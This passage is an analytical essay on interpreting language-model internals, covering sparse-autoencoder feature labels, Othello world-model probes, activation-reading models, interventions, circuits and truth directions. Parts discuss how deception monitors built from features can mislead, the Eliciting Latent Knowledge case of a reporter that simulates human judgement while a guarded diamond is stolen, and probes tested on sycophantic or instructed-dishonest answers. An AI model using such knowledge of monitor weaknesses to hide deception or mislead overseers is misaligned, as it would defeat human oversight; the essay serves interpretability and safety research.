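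A feature labelled as representing a complex activity may instead respond to the words that usually accompany that activity. To find "reasoning" features, researchers often compare step-by-step solutions with other text and pick the features whose activity differs most, but step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the top 100 features from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases most associated with each feature's activation into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features.

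For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the features. Others were paraphrases of the reasoning passages that had activated them most, which kept the meaning but no longer activated them. No feature met all of Ma and colleagues' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

They also give a mathematical reason why sparsity might favour the typical words. In their simplified model, an activation vector has one component for a fixed cue, such as "wait", and many components that vary with the reasoning. If the features are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty λ reduces each component by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. Suppose the cue has size 3, the reasoning is spread over 100 components with a typical size of 1, and λ is 4. The penalty reduces the cue to size 1 and removes about 95 of the 100 reasoning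 components, even though the 100 together were more than three times as long as the cue.

The criteria were strict, and a model's reasoning could be spread over many features that would each fail them. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt the label "reasoning" on a single feature chosen this way, but it is only weak evidence that the models don't reason.

An accurate description of the text that activates a feature still leaves out the feature's effect on the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features with the model's vocabulary to find which input words activate a feature and which output words it makes more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, features tied to a recognisable group of input words were common in early layers and very rare after the first third of the model. The share tied to a recognisable group of output words rose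 from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. The label "coffee" could mean that the text has mentioned coffee or that the model is about to mention it, and the activating passages alone may not show which.

### Scores for random networks

A good label score does not by itself show that a model has learned a concept, because features from a network that has learned nothing can score similarly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a passage. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The difference was clearer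 for the smallest models than for the larger ones.

In another control, each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that an SAE can find features for individual words even in a network with random weights because such a network normally gives the same word a similar vector each time. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". "The word 'papers'" is an accurate label for such a feature, but it describes a regularity in the text that the network has merely passed on.

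Heap and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of network by measuring how many different words each feature responded to. In the trained models this variety increased in later layers, while in the random ones most features still responded to only one or a few words. Their result therefore casts doubt on the score, but not on the view that trained models have more interesting features.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, every feature's direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of its starting point. The average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same design, although training can still change a direction considerably within that limit. When they instead randomly chose and fixed the input directions that activate each feature, only about 30% of the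 features scored above 0.7. The score can therefore detect some kinds of failure, but not reliably.

In another test, they took several concepts, such as a text's language or sentiment, and for each one picked the feature that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. The best features of an ordinary SAE classified about 70% of cases correctly, and so did the best features of an SAE whose directions were random and fixed. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A search of an SAE's features for "deception" will always return a best match, whether or not the SAE has isolated deception.

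### Othello and the choice of categories

The best evidence that an analyst's vocabulary can fail to fit a model comes from a model of the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games written as lists of squares. The model was given neither a board nor the rules, but the next move it rated most likely was legal 99.99% of the time.

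To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reached an error rate of 1.7%. They concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself. But nonlinear probes on an untrained copy of the model were still wrong about a quarter of the time, so a probe can't compute the board from just any activations.

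In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy they report for each method at its best layer.

| Method | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of the square at that point in the game | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
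| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra shows how one set of categories can look linear and the other nonlinear. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let c be the disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = m × t. Suppose the activations contain m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can add m and t in any proportion but can't multiply them, so it can recover m but not c.

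The algebra is symmetrical, since m = c × t as well. If the model had stored c and t instead, colour would have looked linear and "mine" nonlinear. Addition and quus are related in a similar way, but for Othello the activations show which pair of variables the model stored.

"Mine" may be the model's own category or only the simpler description of its activations. Interventions don't settle this, because Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's board about equally well with either set of categories. They also doubted that there is always a fact about which feature is natural, writing that what counts as natural "may be in the eye of the beholder". In their example, a network computes gravity, which depends on the square of a distance, and one neuron holds that square. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

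But simplicity is less arbitrary here than in an English definition. Each part of the network begins by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix, so information that a linear probe can find is directly available to the network's later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to one player's moves. These heads switch between odd and even turns as the player to move changes. The rules of Othello treat the players alike, so to predict legal moves the model needs information about whose disc is whose, but not which colour it is. These facts about the mechanism and the task support the labels "mine" and "yours" independently of the probe's accuracy.

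The evidence supports a distinction between the player about to move and the opponent, but not the first-person meaning of "mine". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and "belongs to the player about to move" fits the activations just as well without suggesting that the model has a side. The board representation also doesn't explain everything the model does, since late in the game the model often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board correctly.

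*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the pattern, finding that the same categories work with a linear probe even in a one-layer model. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the method to games in which the same moves lead to different boards under different rules. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns that a high probe score may reflect only what is already obvious from the input, so we should compare it with how well simple facts about the input predict the answer. The 61.8% for guessing in the table above is a simple comparison of this kind.

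Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the linear directions are basic or built from simpler parts. The usual probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, such as "D4 is mine". Their probe instead learns one vector for each square and one for each state, along with a rule for combining them. It reached 99% accuracy with 42% fewer parameters, and they could recover the usual linear directions from it. Another version, which splits each square into a row and a column, also worked. Edits based on any of these probes changed the model's moves as expected, with almost no errors.

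All of these probes distinguish the player about to move from the opponent. They differ in whether they treat "D4 is mine" as a single item, a combination of "D4" and "mine", or a combination of a row, a column and "mine". The evidence from the model thus gives us good reason to prefer "mine" to "black", but less reason to choose one of these ways of dividing up the board over the others.

### Models trained to translate activations

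Some researchers train a language model to answer questions in ordinary English about whole activation vectors, instead of labelling single features. Such a model serves as a translation manual, although nobody can read its rules.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced one method in *LatentQA*. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations as it processed a conversation. Another language model wrote questions and answers about how the first model would behave, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues then trained a copy of the first model to give these answers when it received the recorded activations in place of some of its usual input.

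*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened the training to include yes-or-no questions about many kinds of text and the task of predicting nearby words from an activation. The researchers tested the oracle on models they had further trained to add information, such as facts about invented people. The oracle could recover some of this information from activations on text that did not contain it, even though it had not been trained on activations from such models.

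This kind of check matters because a translator may have learned a lot about the world. If an activation shows that the text mentions Paris, the translator can add that Paris is in France whether or not the original model represented this. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that translators could do well on existing tests without access to the original model's activations. In controlled experiments, their descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the translators rather than in the original model. Testing with invented facts avoids this problem because the translator can't have learned them anywhere else.

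A harder problem comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what a camera will show. If thieves put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the system may have represented the theft in order to predict the video. They suppose we train a second network, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and tell us whether the diamond is still there.

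We can train the reporter only on cases where we are confident of the answer. It might learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the system represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers when people are right, so they do equally well in training. When the thieves fool the camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is safe.

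"Deception" and "what a typical reader would recognise as deception" are rival labels of the same kind. An analyst can separate most rival labels by writing a passage that fits only one of them. But the two reporters differ only in cases that people get wrong, so we can't find the correct answers by studying the video more closely. If we stage a theft ourselves, we know the answer even though the video looks normal. This would expose a reporter that simulates someone who has seen only the video, but not one that simulates us, with everything we know about the staged theft.

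Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered favouring reporters that are simple or quick to run, and described how each strategy could fail. If the system's categories are very unlike ours, translating them could be complicated. The system may also already contain a good model of how people think, which the reporter can reuse. A human simulator could then be simpler than a reporter that translates the system's categories.

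Their distinction also assumes that the system's state has a correct translation, which is plausible for an ordinary theft. But suppose the system tracks only arrangements of atoms, and somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with others of the same kind. Whether "the diamond" is still in the vault then depends on how we use the word, and two direct translators could answer differently without either misreading the system.

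Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) are trained without human answers about what an activation means. One model turns an activation vector into text, and another is trained to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training for accurate reconstruction rewards text that carries the information needed to rebuild the vector, but doesn't by itself reward the first model for simulating a person's conclusions.

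But accurate reconstruction does not fix what the words mean either. Suppose the writer swapped "safe" and "stolen" throughout, and the reader swapped them back before rebuilding the vector. Every reconstruction would be just as accurate, but every English description of the vault would be wrong. The changes cancel out, as they do with Quine's proxy functions. The writer probably won't do this, because it starts out as an ordinary language model that already uses the words in their usual way. To check that it still does, we have to compare its descriptions with cases where we know whether the diamond is there.

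## What interventions show about what a feature represents

The passages that activate a feature show what it responds to, but the model might not use it. Hu and colleagues mention a similar case in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Intervening on a feature can show whether the model uses it. If we change the feature and the output changes as we would expect from the feature's label, we have a kind of evidence for the label that no collection of passages could provide.

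An interpretation of a feature should predict both what an intervention will change and what it will leave unchanged. A language model normally completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France". Suppose an analyst thinks that certain features record which country a city is in. If we replace their values with those from a prompt about Tokyo, the model should answer "Japan" but still treat French as the language of Paris. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RAVEL that tests for both. If we tested only whether the country changed, we couldn't tell features for the country from features for the city as a whole.

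### Causal relevance and causal role

If intervening on a component changes the model's output, this shows that the component is causally relevant, but not what its causal role is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed important for answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones.

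Yavuz gave these neurons, which one might naturally label "capital cities", the values they have on other capital questions, and the answers didn't change. The neurons' activity was nearly the same on every question, so it could carry little information about which capital was right. A feature can be necessary for a correct answer without carrying the information that determines it. To test a "deception" label, we should therefore replace the feature's value with its value in a similar text without deception, as well as setting it to zero.

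The size of an effect can also be misleading, because the rest of the system responds to the change. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches. Briefly silencing it disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The brief intervention had disturbed other regions that depend on this one. In language models, later layers can partly make up for the loss of an attention head, so a small effect from removing a head doesn't prove that it normally does little.

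### Harding's criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) combines the two kinds of principle that Chalmers describes, information and use. On Harding's criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

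Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we can look for information about parts of speech in the activations, remove it, and see whether the model gets worse at judging grammar. We can also edit the activations so that they mark "waltzes" as a noun, and see whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, we have good reason to say that the model misrepresented the word.

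*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. This seems a real drawback, since we would like to say that a model represents parts of speech, not only that it does so when judging grammar. The paper also leaves misrepresentation out of its own criteria, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

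The third criterion is the hardest to apply without relying on the interpreter's assumptions. According to *Use and usability* (2026), we can count something as a misrepresentation only if we assume a task or a format in which the system can use information. For example, the Othello-playing model seems to misrepresent the colour of many discs if we assume that it can use only linear information, but most of these supposed errors disappear if we allow nonlinear information.

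Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a related problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Suppose a network judges whether two pictures match, and is right about every pair except one. We can say that it represents sameness and gets this pair wrong, or that it represents sameness with one exception and gets every pair right. The second description fits the network perfectly, much as quus can fit Karl's arithmetic, so an interpreter who always chose the best-fitting description would never find an error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first description may still explain more, because it is simpler or because a larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake to correct.

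### When a feature's triggers and effects diverge

Hoang and colleagues compared what features respond to with the effects of removing them. They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some features, which they called value-like, seemed to carry a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country. Others, which they called pointer-like, seemed to support an operation on whatever the prompt contained, such as copying an earlier word. They found the pointer-like candidates by looking for features active on at least 90% of a task's examples.

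The table gives their results for one of the SAEs, a TopK design. They tested only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before removal was 100%. For comparison, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen features with similar levels of activity.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
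| Give the label that the prompt attaches to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The selected features clearly matter. Hoang and colleagues then removed features one at a time in many contexts and recorded the changes in the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Removing a feature always subtracts varying amounts of the same direction from the activation vector, but the later layers can turn this into different changes in the output, depending on the rest of the text. Few features shifted the logits in one consistent direction. The effects of value-like features often stayed within a small number of directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

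Effects that vary between prompts don't by themselves count against a feature's label. A feature that helps the model copy a word should favour "enlarged" in one prompt and "apple" in another, as we would expect from the label "copy what came next". If the feature is instead labelled "punctuation" because it happens to be active after commas, the effects show that the label leaves out the main thing the feature does. The study covers only one layer of one model, but it shows that the passages that activate a feature and a consistent effect on the output are separate kinds of evidence.

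Suppose a feature responds to descriptions of deception, but strengthening it makes the model write more formally without making it more deceptive. An information principle would favour the label "deception", and a use principle would favour "formal style". If a theory requires both, neither label is fully right. For practical purposes, we can give the feature two labels, one for its triggers and one for its effects. People rely on the first to monitor a model for signs of deception and on the second to steer it, and it would be a mistake to use evidence for one as evidence for the other.

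### Different steering vectors with similar effects

Even when an intervention works as predicted, another intervention might have worked just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is generally true of steering. Let h be an activation vector, v a steering vector and α the strength of steering. For small changes, the logits o depend on h roughly linearly, and a matrix J gives the effect of each direction:

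o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Now suppose that some direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Such directions make up the null space of J. For any number β:

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

Steering with v + βv₀ has the same effect as steering with v for any number β, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. If we know only what steering does to the output, we can't say which of them is "the" formality vector.

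The algebra is correct, but it applies only if some direction has no effect on the output. A model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand dimensions at each layer, so such a direction may not exist. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect on the output for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B vary mainly along 59 of 4,096 dimensions. But pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could still change the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that these directions are the ones with no effect. Where J has a null space, the ambiguity is fairly mild for any one prompt, because all the equivalent vectors share the component that affects the output, and we can pick out the shortest of them.

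The experiments compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama and Qwen2.5 3B. Classifiers rated the resulting text, and the ratings differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. But the sum still contains all of v, so if the random part has nothing to do with formality, we should expect the text to be about as formal as before. The result therefore doesn't show that two unrelated vectors can have the same effect.

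Another of their tests avoids this problem. They found one vector by comparing prompts that were high and low in a trait, and another by finding the direction in which the activations varied most. The two were often nearly perpendicular, but the ratings never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors even pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. But these figures only compare the vectors with each other. Two vectors that left sentiment unchanged would also get similar ratings, so the similarity means little unless each vector also does better than no steering.

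Judging by the logits, the added vectors appear to have had an effect. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them another 40.9. For truthfulness, the added vector had a larger effect than steering (118.2 compared with 113.1). Replacing v with a random vector changed the logits even more, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but replacement also removes the effect of v. If the effects of v and the new vector are unrelated and equally large, adding should move the logits about 0.71 times as far as replacing, and the ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that very different vectors are equivalent, although the algebra shows how they could be.

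### Many circuits for one small task

The evidence is stronger for circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

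One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both interpretations fit, although the neuron is only adding. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore conflict only because the method requires every neuron to be a logic gate.

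Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Suppose an algorithm for XOR first computes whether either input is 1, and we think certain neurons hold the result. We run the network on two different pairs of inputs, copy the activity of those neurons from the second run into the first, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with the copied value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect accuracy, so passing this test doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses.

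The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With five neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations was about 910,000, and no network of any size had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This suggests that a small network trained on one easy task allows many solutions, and that a model trained on more tasks may allow fewer. But Méloux and colleagues are right that this still needs to be shown for large models.

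In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which a model that has read A B C D and later reads A B C should predict D. They varied how common the words were and ran an automatic search for circuits three times for each condition, which gave them 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. One might conclude from these differences that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

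But connections that the search had found only for rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all the models except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two different rules, and in six of these their tests correctly found two mechanisms. The method can therefore detect a real difference, although it might miss one inside a component. So the circuits here seem to be different samples of one computation, although they are not unique.

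Yavuz found something similar with questions that take two steps. To reach the answer "Scar" in one of them, the model must first identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. In each of three small models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and set them to the values they have when the model gives the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to a simpler question. This made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

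So we can't call one such subset "the" Simba neurons. But the neurons' effects were mostly additive, so the two subsets may be parts of a single signal spread over many neurons. Neither study found two really different algorithms that fit a large model equally well.

### Can we match any network to any algorithm?

According to the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if parts of the network's activity can be matched to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on those parts has the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the variables. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of objects, such as two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face. The goal is to determine whether the pairs are alike, in that the objects match in both or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks the first pair for a match, then the second, and then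 compares the results. Researchers found this algorithm in a trained network, but only after they rotated its activation space, because no separate groups of neurons held the two results.

If we allow rotations, we might also allow more complicated changes to the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any reversible change, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs that task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to fit the steps of the algorithm in order. Real language models roughly meet these assumptions.

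The map between a network and an algorithm could be an enormous lookup table. Since every input has its own activation vector, the table can pair each vector with the value the algorithm would compute at that point for that input. When we intervene on this value, the table can supply another vector that makes the later layers give the required answer. Because the table carries out all of the algorithm's computation, we learn almost nothing about the network.

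Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't perform the task. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should predict "Juana". The algorithm records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and answers with the other person's name. The researchers trained neural networks to map between this algorithm and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. These maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

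This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a successful intervention as proof, but the same experiments suggest how to limit it. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage of the model's training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. How simple a map can be therefore depends partly on what the model has learned. The maps also failed, as a lookup table would, when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in the maps' training data.

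Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm we can match to it, but they deny that every match is explanatory. We want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't seen. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we can predict that the child will also solve it with shapes and arrows. A contrived match doesn't support such a prediction. Geiger and colleagues expect a match to generalise better if it relies on parts of the network that the network itself uses, which is one reason to prefer linear maps.

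This is a good reply, and it uses prediction to help narrow the possible interpretations, as Lewis uses naturalness. But it also gives the interpreter a larger role, because Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation depends on the goals and interests of those who want it. Sutter and colleagues add that nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The problem is less severe for SAE features, since a feature is already a direction and we don't need an unrestricted map to find it. It becomes worse if defending a label such as "deception" requires a complicated combination of many features.

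### What training history and environment could add

All these interventions compare a network's internal states with its outputs. They don't show how those states relate to things in the world, which is what a proxy function changes. Some philosophers therefore look at the network's history. According to teleological theories, a state represents what it has the function of responding to or bringing about, and it gets this function from a process such as natural selection or learning. Nicholas Shea holds that an internal state is a representation when a system exploits the state's relation to the world, such as a correlation, to perform a task or function. Natural selection and learning explain why such systems exist.

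These theories can explain misrepresentation in a way that theories based only on present behaviour can't. If training shaped a network to detect sameness, its odd answer about one pair is an error, even though "sameness with one exception" fits its behaviour better. These theories also imply that two networks with identical weights could represent different things because they had different histories, so even complete access to a network's weights and activations would not be enough to interpret it.

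Harding points out that it is often unclear which part of a model's history should count in determining a feature's function. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further with other goals. The model may also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights. Developers also keep the models that do well and abandon others, which is a kind of selection. The first stage of training might give a feature one function and the next stage a different one.

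In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI, the view that what a system's states mean depends on its history and surroundings as well as what is inside it. They build on theories that Saul Kripke and others developed for human language, but argue that these theories rely too much on features peculiar to humans. Their main example is an invented system called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Nothing in its calculations shows that this number is about credit. With other training data, the same program could have ended up estimating people's political views. The score is about credit because of the system's history, in which its designers trained it on millions of old cases to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given.

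But this history also fits a rival interpretation, since the number could represent the score an assessor would have given Lucie rather than how creditworthy she is. Suppose the assessors underrated people who often moved house, although these people repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. If Lucie has moved often, her low score is a mistake if it represents her creditworthiness, but correct if it represents what an assessor would have given her. SmartCredit would have received the same training either way, just as the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well on cases that people judge correctly.

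One could argue that SmartCredit represents the assessors' scores, because training rewarded it only for matching them. One could also argue from a longer history that it represents creditworthiness. People with high scores tended to repay their loans, which is why the bank trusted its assessors and later kept SmartCredit. Both histories happened, so to choose between the two contents we have to decide which history gave the system its function.

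## From an active feature to a belief

A belief is an attitude to something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed today, so a feature for the bridge is not yet a belief. Even a model that represents the bridge as closed may only be quoting a newspaper or writing a story. To believe that the bridge is closed, the model has to take this as true and rely on it, for example by inferring that buses will go another way and recommending the ferry.

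Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a language model could internally mark a sentence as true or false, or give it a level of confidence, and use this tag along with other information to produce its output. Critics object that a system trained only to predict the next word doesn't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Humans are partly products of selection for reproduction, yet we keep track of the truth about many things.

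They look for the tag inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on models. To find out whether somebody thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. This test depends on the person wanting the dollar and being able to collect it, but a model can't collect it and may have no desire for money.

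### Four standards for a truth direction

The usual candidate for such a tag is a truth direction, along which a linear probe separates true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether such a direction represents belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the direction to separate true sentences from false ones on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. This is a form of charity restricted to easy questions. Lewis's version would require only beliefs that are reasonable given the evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein prefer truth because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. But we can test only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. Most of the true sentences in a test set will also be ones that most Westerners believe,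 or that anyone can verify online.

Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with one another. If the direction marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. We can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent direction would not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence doesn't exclude all the rivals either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

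Uniformity requires the same way of reading the tag to work across subjects. If truth pointed one way for sentences about cities and the opposite way for sentences about numbers, we would need a separate rule for each. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard, because a model that tagged truth differently in each subject might still track the truth, but we couldn't read its beliefs on a new subject. Whether a model meets the standard depends partly on our tools, since a better method might find a single rule that works for every subject.

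The use condition requires the model to rely on the tag as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model advises somebody going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. But this test assumes that the model is trying to help. A model that wanted the person to get wet could have used the same belief to recommend the newspaper before we changed anything.

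### How truth directions have done in tests

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that separated true from false sentences well, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't help.

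*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes caused the failures with negation, and proposes that success depends more on the model. It reports tests on models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper found that truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes, but less well to harder sets of questions.

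Poulis and colleagues found that the layer matters too. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, ranking nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. We would expect this if these layers registered only whether the city and the country match, since Paris and France match both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences also worked on negated ones.

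Scores fell again on harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, although a probe trained on five cities reached 0.82. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a simple factual sentence was correct, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one they found when they only presented the sentence. Perhaps the model works out a verdict differently, or more fully, when asked for one.

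A general truth direction may still exist despite these failures, since a probe trained on one kind of sentence may miss it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialised directions exist side by side. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, worked well on the others. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, and on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. But a probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it.

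This looks like uniformity, but it is less clear that the general direction represents truth. After the instruction to be dishonest, the researchers labelled true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe that classifies both these cases and the ordinary ones correctly can't simply be detecting true statements. The general direction also did poorly on use, because the model's answers depended more on specialised directions. Steering along those directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made it slightly less so.

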